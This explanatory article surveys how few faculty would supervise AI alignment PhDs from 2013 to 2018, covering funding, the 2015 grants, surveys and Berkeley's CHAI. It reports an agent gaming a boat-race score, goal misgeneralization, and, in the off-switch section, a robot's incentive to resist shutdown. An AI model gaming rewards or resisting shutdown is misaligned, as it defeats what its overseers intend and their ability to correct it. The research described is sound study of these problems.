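# The shortage of faculty who would supervise AI alignment dissertations before 2019

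## Doctoral advisors and AI alignment: the background

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems, including systems more capable than people, pursue what people intend. It is part of AI safety, the wider field of preventing harm from AI systems, and many writers in the 2010s used the two names interchangeably. A student who wanted to write a doctoral thesis on alignment in that decade needed a professor willing to act as advisor, or "supervisor" in British and Australian usage. In computer science and statistics, a student cannot easily do a doctorate without an advisor, because the advisor controls so much of the degree, though how much varies with the country and the source of funding. At the time, few professors of machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data, worked on alignment.

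### What an advisor controls

In American doctoral programmes, the graduate school makes the formal offer, but professors in the department choose the students. According to Parenthetically Speaking's *Getting a Computer Science PhD in the USA*, a guide by a Brown University computer scientist with long experience of admissions, a departmental committee sets the general standard and keeps the number of offers in line with funding. Individual professors or research groups often decide on applicants in their own area, and the committee decides on the rest. An applicant in 2013 whose statement of purpose was all about alignment could easily have been left to the committee, with no professor to argue for admission.

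Each offer commits somebody to a large sum, which the Brown guide puts at roughly $300,000 per student over about five years. Harchol-Balter (2003), in *Applying to Ph.D. Programs in Computer Science*, written at Carnegie Mellon University, gave a figure of $50,000 or more a year. The advisor raises this money by writing grant proposals to companies and government agencies, then pays the student through a research assistantship, a salaried job working on the advisor's research. Students whose advisors had no grant had to teach instead, and Harchol-Balter had friends who taught for 13 semesters. Carnegie Mellon guaranteed every student a stipend regardless of advisor, and students anywhere could avoid depending on an advisor's grant if they had an outside fellowship.

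According to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Primary source of support*, 40.1 percent of US citizens and permanent residents who finished computer science doctorates between 2013 and 2017 relied mainly on research assistantships, and 18.1 percent on fellowships or scholarships. In mathematics and statistics, only 12.0 percent relied mainly on research assistantships, while 53.4 percent relied on teaching. Statistics students therefore depended less on any one professor's grants than computer science students did. The figures exclude students on temporary visas, who make up a large part of American computer science.

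Funding also affects the choice of topic, since a professor who has promised a funder certain results needs students to produce them. According to Stanford Computer Science's *PhD Advising Guide*, some advisors let students work on whatever they like and offer help when asked, others make most of the important decisions and treat the student as an assistant, and most fall somewhere in between. Professors tend to engage more deeply with research that interests them, so a student whose interests have moved away from the advisor's but who still wants close guidance may have to change either the project or the advisor. Stanford tells students that changing advisors carries no stigma. For a student set on alignment, a hands-off advisor and a fellowship could be enough to get started, but the student would probably have to work for several years without much expert criticism.

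Under the *EECS Graduate Handbook* (2024), which covers electrical engineering and computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, the advisor decides when the thesis is ready for approval and chairs the committee that examines it. A student who has not settled on a permanent advisor by the end of the second semester cannot continue in the programme. By special request, the advisor may be a professor from another department if nobody in EECS has the right expertise, or a sufficiently distinguished outsider if a Berkeley professor serves as co-advisor. Either exception might help a student whose topic nobody in the department understood, though both still require some professor's agreement. The advisor shares the final decision with the rest of the committee. Under the University of Oregon's *Dissertation Committee Policy*, for example, a committee of at least four, usually chaired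 by the advisor, decides whether the dissertation is acceptable.

These handbooks are more recent than the years in question, but Harchol-Balter's guide, written a decade before 2013, describes much the same dependence on the advisor's money. Students in the 2010s probably faced it too.

An advisor's influence lasts beyond graduation, because the advisor normally writes the most important reference when a student applies for a postdoctoral or faculty post. According to the Brown guide, an admissions letter carries much more weight when readers know the writer's standards, and the same is probably true in hiring. A warm reference from an alignment researcher at a small nonprofit would not easily have replaced one from a well-known professor. The dissertation topic could also hurt a student's chances. Andrew Critch, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI),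 an alignment nonprofit, warned in *Deliberate Grad School* that a neglected subject might not be fashionable enough to win a good postdoctoral offer.

### Applying to a named supervisor

British and Australian universities usually expect applicants to find a supervisor before admission. Cambridge's Department of Computer Science and Technology accepts applicants only if "an appropriate and willing supervisor is available". Applicants propose their own topic in a statement of up to 3,000 words and need the proposed supervisor's permission to apply. A panel and a degree committee must also approve the application, and applicants seek funding through separate competitions with earlier deadlines. The University of St Andrews' *How to apply* sets out a similar process, in which the student and supervisor agree on the proposal before the student applies. The Australian National University (ANU),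 in Canberra, also expects applicants to secure a supervisor first, and generally awards scholarships to the top 10 to 15 percent of applicants.

Under this system, a student with an unusual topic gets no place if no supervisor wants the proposal. An American student could enter with a conventional interest in machine learning and spend the first year looking for a supervisor. Stanford students, for instance, work with a different professor in each quarter of that year. But British and Australian applicants find out before enrolling whether anyone will take their topic, and a scholarship won in open competition makes them less dependent on the supervisor's grants.

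The supervisor also has less say over the result. In Britain, according to the national quality agency's *Doctoral Degree Characteristics* (2015), at least two examiners usually conduct the oral examination, at least one from outside the university, and a supervisor who attends plays no active part in the decision. ANU's *HDR Examination Protocol* (2017), which applies to its science and health colleges, requires at least two external experts with no involvement in the project. A thesis on alignment therefore needed outside specialists to recognise it as research, as well as a willing supervisor.

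The contrast between the countries does not always hold. Texas State University, on its *Doctoral Faculty* page, tells computer science applicants to find a willing advisor before they apply, much as Cambridge does. Texas Tech University makes any offer conditional on a funded research or teaching post, according to its *Doctor of Philosophy in Computer Science Overview*.

### Alignment and the machine learning of 2013

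OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* describes an agent that the company's researchers trained to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. People who play the game understand that the aim is to finish the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. However, the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, and the researchers assumed that a high score would go with good racing. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and hit targets repeatedly, and it scored well without finishing the race. It maximised the score, but the score was a poor measure of what its designers wanted. This gap is harmless in a game, but alignment researchers worry about it in a system too capable for people to correct easily.

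Researchers have never fully agreed on what counts as alignment. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) identifies one common usage in which a system is aligned if it reliably does what its users want, which includes much ordinary engineering. Christiano's *AI alignment topics*, an undated note on research funding, sets a stricter standard. It calls for AI systems that "robustly advance human interests" and aims the funding at the risk that AI does irreversible damage to the course of society. The looser definition would count many dissertations on reliability as alignment theses, while the stricter one would count very few.

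Around 2013, most machine learning groups worked on problems other than alignment. Leike (2016), in *AI safety syllabus*, a reading guide for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, described machine learning as the study of algorithms that learn to predict, usually from independent and identically distributed data. Such data all come from the same source, so a program's error on examples held back from training is a fair guide to its later error. A typical group took a task such as labelling photographs, accepted the objective as given, and tried to reduce error on a test set that other groups also used.

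Alignment fits this pattern badly. The objective itself is in doubt, and the systems that cause the most concern did not exist in 2013, so researchers had nothing to run the test on. A professor could fairly ask what would count as a result. Even Christiano, who wanted to fund such work, expected the money to go to topics outside the usual research paradigms or to people with unusual backgrounds, though he would not rule out a project for being traditional.

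### Neighbouring areas

Five areas of research lie close enough to alignment to matter for doctoral students.

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment it does not know, receives a numerical reward based on how well it is doing, and learns by trial and error to maximize the total. The boat in CoastRunners learned this way.

In safe reinforcement learning, the agent must also avoid harmful behaviour during training or use. Researchers may build a penalty for risk into the objective or restrict what the agent can try while it explores. For example, a robot that learns to walk by trial and error should learn to avoid stairs without first falling down them.

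In value learning, a system infers what people want from their behaviour or feedback instead of receiving a fixed goal. One technique, inverse reinforcement learning, takes observed behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. This is difficult because many different rewards can explain the same behaviour, and people often act against their own interests.

Robustness is a system's ability to keep working when its data are corrupt or differ from its training data. *Goal misgeneralization in deep reinforcement learning* (2022) distinguishes two ways an agent can fail in unfamiliar conditions. It may stop doing anything useful, or it may keep its skills but pursue the wrong goal. In the paper's example, an agent learns to reach a coin that is always in the same place. When the researchers move the coin, the agent still goes competently to the old spot.

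Interpretability covers methods for making a model's workings or decisions understandable to people. Some researchers build models simple enough to read, such as a short list of if-then rules for a medical diagnosis. Others try to explain a large neural network after training, for instance by finding which parts of an image led it to a given label.

### From 2012 to 2016

- **2012:** Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Their program used deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, and much of the field soon turned to the method.
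- **2014:** The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which argued that people might be unable to control an AI far more capable than themselves.
- **2015:** In January the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, held a conference in Puerto Rico and released an open letter calling for research to make AI robust and beneficial. Elon Musk gave $10 million for AI safety research.
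- **2016:** "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper that restated alignment questions as machine learning problems, appeared in June. In August Stuart Russell launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley.

An American doctorate takes about six years. A student who began in the autumn of 2012 would normally have chosen an advisor a year before Bostrom's book came out, and would have been well past halfway when CHAI opened.

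### Belief, knowledge and willingness

A professor might not have helped a student who wanted to work on alignment because the professor didn't believe the problem mattered, knew too little about it, or was unwilling to let a student work on it. In practice, a professor could have one of these reasons without the others, though people often call them all scepticism.

A professor who thinks the subject is overblown may still let a student pursue it, especially if a fellowship funds the student. Someone who takes the danger seriously may have read nothing technical about it and be unable to judge a thesis. A professor with both belief and knowledge may still refuse because a grant requires work on something else, or for fear that the student will never get a job. Cambridge's phrase "appropriate and willing" covers knowledge and willingness, but does not require the supervisor to believe the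 topic is important.

Advice to students in these years mostly concerned how to work around advisors' unwillingness to supervise alignment research. Critch suggested that students who could not write directly on AI safety choose a related, more popular topic and learn the rest in their spare time. Leike recommended that doctoral students first build expertise in machine learning or a nearby discipline, then turn to safety in perhaps the last year or two. Under both plans, students needed very little from an advisor at the start but spent much of the doctorate on other things.

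Belief, knowledge and willingness also leave different kinds of evidence. A signature on the 2015 open letter is weak evidence of belief, because the letter was general enough for many researchers to sign without worrying about superintelligence. Publications are a better guide to knowledge. Evidence of willingness comes from the theses a professor supervised, or from students' reports of asking for supervision. A refusal is hard to interpret, since professors turn away good students on every topic when they lack money or time. It is much more informative if the professor accepted the same student for a different topic.

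## How many faculty would supervise alignment theses from 2013 to 2018

Nobody seems to have counted the professors who would have supervised an alignment thesis between 2013 and 2018. The number was almost certainly small, at least until 2016. People who advised students at the time described a shortage. When the Future of Life Institute awarded its first AI safety grants in 2015, only 16 computer science professors won money for research, and only one of them proposed to work directly on alignment. The evidence is incomplete, and a professor who never applied for a grant might still have agreed to supervise a student.

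### Reports from people who advised students

The most direct account of the shortage comes from Critch's post *Interested in AI Alignment?*, which urged students to apply to Berkeley. Critch wrote that two years earlier it had been "pretty hard to find tenured faculty" who would take on a student or postdoc to work on alignment. He now promised to help anyone admitted to a Berkeley doctorate in computer science, mathematics, logic or statistics find an advisor who would support such research. The post is undated, but it describes CHAI as just forming and application deadlines as close, so Critch probably wrote it in the autumn of 2016. He would then be describing late 2014, soon after *Superintelligence* came out.

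MIRI's office was two minutes' walk from the campus, and Critch had earned his doctorate in mathematics at Berkeley, so he probably knew the faculty well. He was also recruiting, which gave him a reason to stress how much things had improved. His remark covers only tenured faculty, although assistant professors supervise doctorates too. Even in 2016 he expected students to need his introductions once they arrived, and they had to get through admissions without his help. Applicants still could not easily tell from outside which professors to name.

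Luke Muehlhauser, who had run MIRI until 2015, wrote that no university in the world had a graduate programme in "long-term AI safety". His post, reprinted by the Lifeboat Foundation as *If you're an "AI safety lurker," now would be a good time*, probably dates from around the end of 2015, because it mentions coming jobs at Cambridge, Imperial College London and Berkeley, which announced a joint centre on the future of AI with Oxford that December. Oxford had already advertised one job twice because nobody suitable had applied the first time.

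American doctorates belong to departments, so a student could have written on alignment without a dedicated programme, in any computer science department with a willing professor. Oxford's failed search is stronger evidence of the shortage, since the university had money and an open post but could not find a candidate with the right training. With so few people to hire, departments had little chance of adding a professor who could train others.

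In December 2015, 80,000 Hours warned in *How to pursue a career in research to lower the risks from superintelligent machines* of "some professional risk" because the wider academic community did not yet respect the subject. Its staff had spoken to leading academics, the head of MIRI and managers at AI companies. They reported that some organisations, especially those with strong academic ties, had more trouble finding researchers than money. They also thought that people who left the field would have good options, especially in the technology industry. The risk was therefore mainly to academic careers, the kind most doctoral advisors know best.

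The few institutes already working on alignment could not make up for the shortage of supervisors. MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute each had a budget of about $1 million a year, according to *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), a review by the charity evaluator GiveWell. MIRI could not award degrees, and the Future of Humanity Institute was part of Oxford's philosophy faculty.

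### Counting the 2015 grantees

The 2015 grants allow a rough count of professors with at least some interest in the subject. Nearly 300 applicants competed for money from Musk and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). The Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) lists 37 winners, who shared $7.1 million. Twenty-nine gave a university as their institution.

The list includes no job titles, and many of the 29 could not have supervised a computer science thesis. Christiano, Ramana Kumar, Jacob Steinhardt and Michael Webb were doctoral students. Eight others held research posts or worked in other fields, such as philosophy and international relations. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, received a grant for a one-day meeting on AI and employment. The remaining 16 were computer science professors with research grants.

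| Professor | University | Proposed research | Grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Aiken | Stanford | Proofs that AI software is mathematically correct | $100,813 |
| Vincent Conitzer | Duke | AI that makes plausible moral judgements | $200,000 |
| Thomas Dietterich | Oregon State | Acting safely in unforeseen situations | $200,000 |
| Stefano Ermon | Stanford | Probabilistic reasoning with guarantees | $250,000 |
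| Percy Liang | Stanford | Detecting failures under new conditions | $255,160 |
| David Parkes | Harvard | Rules for systems of many interacting AIs | $200,000 |
| André Platzer | Carnegie Mellon | Verifying AI in cars, aircraft and robots | $200,000 |
| Francesca Rossi | Padova | Ethical principles in joint human-machine decisions | $275,000 |
| Benjamin Rubinstein | Melbourne | Testing learning systems against attackers | $98,532 |
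| Stuart Russell | Berkeley | Learning human preferences from behaviour | $342,727 |
| Bart Selman | Cornell | Computational limits on superhuman AI | $24,950 |
| Manuela Veloso | Carnegie Mellon | Robots that explain their decisions | $200,000 |
| Daniel Weld | Washington | Planning without harmful side effects | $200,000 |
| Michael Wellman | Michigan | Risks from AI in financial markets | $200,000 |
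| Michael Wooldridge | Oxford | A code of ethics for AI research | $125,000 |
| Brian Ziebart | Illinois at Chicago | Cautious predictions when conditions change | $134,247 |

These grants came to about $3 million. The applicants' summaries, in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, give a better idea of how close each project was to alignment. Russell's was the closest. He asked how a system that reasons better than people could infer their values while allowing for their limits. For example, the system should not conclude from people's failure to cure cancer that they do not care about it.

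Eight of the others proposed to work on problems close to alignment. Dietterich, Liang, Rubinstein and Ziebart worked on robustness. Dietterich, for instance, wanted a system that would rule out unsafe outcomes before pursuing its goal and would ask people for help when it met something new. Veloso worked on explanation, Weld on harmful side effects, and Conitzer and Rossi on moral principles. A student interested in alignment could have found a thesis topic in any of these projects, though some were only loosely related to it. The other seven professors worked on questions further from alignment, such as software correctness, markets and research ethics.

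The field had some expertise in 2015, but little of it belonged to professors who could admit and supervise doctoral students. Some of the proposals closest to alignment came from people who could not. Christiano proposed to study systems that act as a human overseer would have told them to, had one been involved. Kumar wanted to build simple agents that reason about whether to trust modified versions of themselves. Owain Evans, a researcher at Oxford, planned to infer people's preferences even when they procrastinate and plan poorly. Benja Fallenstein of MIRI worked on agents that would not resist having their goals corrected.

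### A grant was not an offer to supervise

A professor could take safety money without wanting a student to write a safety thesis. Open Philanthropy, which had contributed $1,186,000, reviewed the grants in April 2017. By then its staff had become more concerned about proposals that addressed safety in name only, while the researchers carried on with work they would have done anyway. They named no projects, so it is unclear how many of the 16 this applied to. Daniel Dewey, who had helped run the round and later joined the foundation, thought four of the 37 projects were especially likely to help the field grow, though he had not evaluated them in depth.

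The grants were often too small to pay for a graduate student. Many of the projects ran for three years on an average of about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would expect one student to cost. The institute also had to pay its multi-year grants as a series of one-year awards, which made hiring harder to plan. A professor who had to find five years of support for each student would have needed other funding.

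But the list leaves out some professors who were willing to supervise. Marcus Hutter of ANU, whose students wrote theses on safe general AI, is not on it. More than 250 applications failed, and some of the unsuccessful applicants may have been happy to take a student. Other professors may have been willing but did not need a small grant.

In 2015, a student who wanted to work on alignment in the strict sense could probably have found only a handful of suitable computer science professors worldwide, including Russell and Hutter. Students willing to work on robustness, explanation or machine ethics could have approached at least eight more, and surely others who had not won a grant.

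By 2018 students had more potential supervisors to choose from. *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (Conn, 2018) lists ten winners of the institute's second round, which focused more narrowly on the safety and strategy of general AI. Seven were professors of AI or a closely related science, and of these only Ermon had been among the 16 in 2015. His first grant was for reliable probabilistic inference and his second was for value alignment. His interests may have changed, or the institute may only have been asking for different work. Hutter received $276,000, and the other newcomers included Dorsa Sadigh at Stanford, Peter Stone at Texas and Josh Tenenbaum at MIT.

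A later, undated list from 80,000 Hours, *Potential PhD Supervisors, AI Alignment / Safety*, names 58 people. Only Conitzer, Russell and Wellman are also among the 16 professors of 2015. Steinhardt, a student when he received his grant, is on the later list as a Berkeley professor. The two lists used different criteria, so a professor's absence from the later one is weak evidence of lost interest. The comparison does suggest that some of the growth came from students becoming professors, which takes many years.

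### Why professors held back

Many researchers thought the problem was too remote to work on. Andrew Ng, a Stanford machine learning researcher who then led AI research at the Chinese company Baidu, said in 2015 that he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. He did not rule out that advanced AI could one day be dangerous, but he thought researchers had more useful things to do in the meantime.

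Even someone who expects the danger to be real may doubt that research done now will apply to machines built decades later on different principles. Owen Cotton-Barratt, of the Centre for Effective Altruism in Oxford, won a 2015 grant to study this question. He did not expect superintelligent systems to share the architectures of the day, which might be a reason to build up the field's long-term abilities rather than solve particular problems. But he also pointed out that people can only work on near-term problems in the near term, while long-term ones will attract more researchers later.

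In the grant summary, Fallenstein replied that simple models of future AI might be as useful as the equation for a rocket's motion under ideal conditions, which the Russian scientist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky derived in 1903, long before anyone could build a spacecraft. However, Tsiolkovsky could rely on physics that would still hold when engineers built the rockets, and nobody in 2015 had comparable laws for advanced AI. Bas Steunebrink, a grantee at the Swiss laboratory IDSIA who was also worried about powerful AI, objected that the usual mathematical proofs about such systems rested on unrealistic assumptions. A professor could share the long-term worry and still doubt that a student could write a sound thesis about it.

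Reputation was another obstacle. Müller and Bostrom (2016), who surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, noted that some people were concerned about superintelligence while others ignored it or treated it as science fiction. A professor in the second group would have had little reason to assign a student the subject.

Some professors did not know enough about alignment to supervise a thesis on it. Critch told applicants in 2016 that the field had no experts with 30 years of experience, and that anyone who wanted to learn a mature discipline from a master should look elsewhere. Funding was also scarce before 2015. Rossi, then president of the main international AI conference organisation, said the new grants filled a gap in research funding.

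### What machine learning researchers believed in 2016

The belief that alignment mattered was more common than the shortage of advisors might suggest. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) surveyed people who had published at the 2015 NIPS and ICML conferences, two of the main venues for machine learning. They contacted 1,634 authors in May and June 2016, and 352 (21 percent) replied.

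One question presented Russell's argument about AI systems whose goals differ from people's. If a system's objective depends on only some of the variables in the function it optimises, the system will often push the others to extreme values, because the objective doesn't penalise this. If people care about one of those other variables, the result could be very bad for them. For example, a delivery robot rewarded only for speed loses no reward when it breaks the parcels.

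About 70 percent of those who answered thought this pointed to at least a moderately important problem, though only about 5 percent placed it among the most important in the field. More than 60 percent thought working on it at the time was less valuable than working on other problems in AI. Many researchers therefore held a milder version of Ng's view, accepting that there was a problem but not that it was the best use of anyone's time yet.

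Their forecasts help explain this. On average, they gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years, or within 74 years among those who had taken their first degree in North America. Someone who expected to wait that long could reasonably leave the problem to a later generation of students.

The respondents were more favourable to safety research when asked about society as a whole. Grace and her colleagues found that 48 percent wanted society to give more priority to research on minimising the risks of AI, and 12 percent wanted less. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that the long-run outcome would be extremely bad, such as human extinction. AI Impacts, the project behind the survey, questioned 2,778 authors in 2023, and about 70 percent wanted safety research to have higher priority.

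These answers are only a rough guide to possible advisors. Most of the 2016 respondents worked in academia, but the median career length was six years, so many were students or recent graduates who supervised nobody. A professor could also have wanted society to fund more safety research while expecting other groups to do it.

The low response rate may also have biased the results. The invitation did not mention the survey's subject, which should have made it harder for people with strong views on AI risk to select themselves. The researchers also compared respondents with 399 authors who had not replied and found only small differences in citations, seniority, gender and country of origin. They could not compare the two groups' opinions about safety.

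### Whether a flexible advisor was enough

A student may not have needed an advisor who believed in alignment. In *Deliberate Grad School* (probably 2015), Critch recommended programmes in mathematics, statistics, philosophy and theoretical computer science. He argued that students in these subjects have a lot of free time once they pass their qualifying exams, while those in biology or chemistry may have to spend long hours in a laboratory.

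Critch had used free time during his doctorate to co-found the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills. Several organisers of the 2015 Puerto Rico conference were also graduate students. So students had time for serious projects outside the thesis, but neither of these projects was a dissertation on alignment. Critch later thought he might have done more valuable work during his doctorate if he had decided from the start not to seek a typical postdoc. Even in a flexible programme, he had felt pressure to meet ordinary academic standards.

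Christiano and Kumar are better examples for this side of the argument. Both won alignment grants in their own names as doctoral students, Christiano for $50,000 and Kumar for $36,750, so they evidently had enough freedom to develop their own ideas. Christiano was in theoretical computer science, one of the subjects on Critch's list. But both were unusually able students who already knew alignment researchers, and a newcomer could not count on doing the same.

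Four doctoral students made a similar case for flexibility at a November 2021 panel held by AI Safety Support, an organisation that helped people enter the field. Pablo Moreno, whose university had nobody who knew much about AI safety, advised applicants to look first for a good supervisor, preferably one open to new topics and happy for students to attend outside conferences and training camps. Stephen Casper thought applicants could put too much weight on finding a safety specialist. In Casper's view, much ordinary research on making AI work better was already relevant and differed from safety research mainly in its framing of the problem. Casper also recommended learning to present the same interests in terms of near-term problems such as self-driving cars and biased models.

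This was sensible advice for 2021, but conditions had been different a few years earlier. Rachel Freedman, another panellist, had aimed for top American programmes such as Berkeley and Stanford because they had people doing relevant work, and all the groups Freedman wanted to join were in such programmes. Freedman said that it was only in the past few years that interest had spread and safety work had become acceptable in non-specialist groups. A student with a sympathetic but uninformed advisor in 2021 could find collaborators elsewhere and read a large technical literature. There were far fewer potential collaborators and much less to read in 2014.

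A flexible advisor may also lack expertise in the student's subject. An open-minded advisor from another area may give excellent advice about proofs or experiments and still miss what a specialist could catch, for example that a problem is too hard for one thesis or that somebody solved it ten years ago under a different name. The student can then lose a year on the wrong question because nobody nearby can see the mistake.

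How much this mattered depended on the topic. A student working on robustness could learn most of what the thesis required from a specialist in statistics or machine learning, whatever the specialist thought about superintelligence. It mattered more for Kumar's project, which combined established tools for checking proofs by computer with questions about self-modifying agents that very few people had studied, so an expert in the tools could judge only part of it. Even the basic definitions were unsettled for a thesis on agents that accept correction. The objection therefore largely holds for neighbouring areas but is much weaker for questions particular to alignment.

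### Students with their own money

Funders could remove at least one of a professor's reasons for refusing to supervise an alignment thesis. In 2018 Open Philanthropy began a fellowship for doctoral students in AI and machine learning. Its fellowship page listed a stipend of $40,000 a year, another $10,000 a year for travel, equipment and other research expenses, and full tuition and fees until the end of the fifth year. The foundation expected to choose three to eight fellows a year. Fellows could change topics within AI and take the money to a different research group or university if they found a better place to work.

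A student whose advisor had promised a funder something else could therefore leave without losing their income. But Open Philanthropy chose only seven of more than 180 applicants for the fellowship's 2018 class, at a total cost of about $1,245,000 over five years, according to its announcement.

Most of the seven already had advisors. Aditi Raghunathan was working on provably reliable machine learning with Liang at Stanford. Felix Berkenkamp was working on safe learning for robots with Andreas Krause at ETH Zurich and Angela Schoellig at Toronto. At Oxford, Ruth Fong studied the internal representations of neural networks under Andrea Vedaldi. Other fellows worked on poker and models of human language, which were further from alignment.

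The foundation selected fellows partly for their interest in the long-term effects of AI, but their advisors did not have to share that interest. Krause and Vedaldi could supervise safe learning and interpretability as ordinary research in their fields. The fellowship gave such students more freedom to move towards alignment research, but they still had to find someone who could judge that work.

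## Berkeley: the Center for Human-Compatible AI

In August 2016, Stuart Russell launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, to work mainly on value alignment. This gave students looking for an advisor who could judge alignment research one obvious place to apply. Russell had co-written the standard textbook on AI, so other researchers could not easily dismiss a thesis he had approved. CHAI's own pages list 13 or 14 doctoral students who had begun their degrees by the end of 2018, but most of them had applied to Berkeley before the centre existed.

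Russell was already supervising this kind of work. The paper that introduced CHAI's central idea came out in June 2016, two months before the launch, and its first author was a Berkeley doctoral student, Dylan Hadfield-Menell. In a statement quoted in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* (Conn, 2016), Russell said that the Future of Life Institute had funded the group's earlier research and that he now hoped to find doctoral students and postdocs to continue it.

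### The 2016 grant

Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy, which awarded Berkeley $5,555,550 over five years. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* names seven professors who would work with Russell:

- **Berkeley:** Pieter Abbeel, Anca Dragan and Tom Griffiths
- **Cornell:** Joseph Halpern and Bart Selman
- **Michigan:** Satinder Singh Baveja and Michael Wellman

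Griffiths was a professor of psychology and cognitive science, and the others were computer scientists. Of the seven, only Selman and Wellman had won Future of Life Institute grants in 2015. For a student at Berkeley, the most useful additions were probably Abbeel, who worked on robot learning, and Dragan, who worked on how robots and people interact. Both could supervise computer science theses, so a student no longer had to depend on Russell alone.

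Russell already had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute and $280,000 from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds research for the US military. The Leverhulme Trust, a British charity, was giving $1.5 million over ten years. But Russell had committed most of this money or soon would, and Open Philanthropy did not expect him to announce a centre without much more funding. He had also applied to the National Science Foundation for $7 million to $10 million over ten years. Open Philanthropy decided not to wait for the result because competition for those grants was strong.

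The new grant came to about $1.1 million a year. Russell thought the centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. At the Brown guide's figure of $300,000 per student, the whole grant would have paid for about 18 doctorates, with nothing left for postdocs, staff or workshops.

Open Philanthropy judged that Russell was more focused on the risks of advanced AI than any comparably senior mainstream academic it knew of. This supports the other evidence of a shortage, since the foundation had good reason to look for such people after making AI risk a major priority that year, though it made this judgment while explaining why it had given Russell more than $5 million.

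With the grant, Open Philanthropy recorded a forecast of a 50 percent chance that, two years later, CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of the foundation's technical advisors would think CHAI had a reasonably good reputation in the field. The foundation keeps the scores of such forecasts in an internal database and does not seem to have published the result of this one.

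Open Philanthropy's later grants suggest that it was satisfied with CHAI's reputation. In January 2021 it renewed its support for another five years, with a grant that now stands at $11,955,246, more than twice the original. It had also supported CHAI in 2017 and 2019 through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that hired staff for the centre. These grants don't show how much CHAI was spending in August 2018. The original grant would have covered only a little over half of $2 million a year, so the forecast could have failed on spending alone.

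### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from observed behaviour. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) pointed out two problems with using this method for alignment. One is that if a robot learns that a person wants coffee in the morning and adopts the same reward, the robot will want coffee too. Designers can fix this by giving the robot the goal of satisfying the person's preferences.

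The other problem, which is harder to fix, is that the method assumes the person does the task as efficiently as possible, as if no robot were there. But someone who makes coffee as fast as possible is a poor teacher, because a good one would explain the steps and show the robot where to find the spare coffee.

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning treats alignment as a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward. The reward depends on θ, one or more numbers that describe what the human wants. The human knows θ, but the robot has only a probability distribution over its possible values, which it updates as it watches the human act. Because they share a reward, both benefit when the human teaches and the robot learns, so the designer does not have to reward teaching or learning separately.

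In one of the paper's examples, the human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human very slightly prefers staples. The robot starts by treating every value of θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

A human working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot could then tell only that θ was below 0.5. Its average estimate would be 0.25, so it would make 90 staples, worth 90 × 0.51 = 45.9. If the human makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot can infer that the human has almost no preference between them. It then makes 50 of each, worth 50, so the human loses 0.02 at first but gains 4.1 from the robot's work.

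Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that acting like an expert working alone is not, in general, the best way to teach a robot. They also proved that finding the best pair of strategies reduces to a decision problem for a single agent, which is still hard but much easier than most games in which the players have different information. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) presents a method for solving larger games, including one about cooking, but states that researchers were "still far from" achieving value alignment in the real world.

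"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" appeared at NIPS and gave professors at least one answer to what would count as a result in alignment. A student could prove a theorem about the game it defined, find a faster way to solve the game, or test whether people behave as the model assumes.

### The off-switch game

A robot whose goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even without a survival instinct, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot would have a reason to leave its switch alone.

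In their game, the robot is considering an action but does not know its value to the human. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off. Being off is worth 0.

Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, while the human knows which it is.

| Robot's choice | Calculation | Expected value |
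|---|---|---|
| Act immediately | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to the human | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | 6 |

The robot does best by deferring, because an informed human allows the action when it is good and presses the switch when it is bad. Compared with acting, deferring avoids an average loss of 0.4 × 10 = 4.

The paper calls the robot's incentive to defer Δ. If U is the value of the action and π(U) is the probability that the human allows it, then

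Δ = E[π(U)U] − max{E[U], 0}

where E stands for an average over the robot's beliefs. The first term is the value of deferring, and the second is the value of the robot's better alternative. If the human always decides correctly, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. Even a robot that is 99 percent sure its action is worth +10 rather than −10 gains slightly by asking, since deferring is worth 9.9 and acting is worth 9.8.

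This changes if the human makes mistakes. If the human in the original example decides wrongly with probability e, deferring is worth 6 − 10e, which is more than 2 only if e is below 0.4. If the human decides by tossing a coin, deferring is worth 1 and the robot does better by acting. A robot that is 95 percent sure of its action should defer only to someone who is wrong less than 5 percent of the time.

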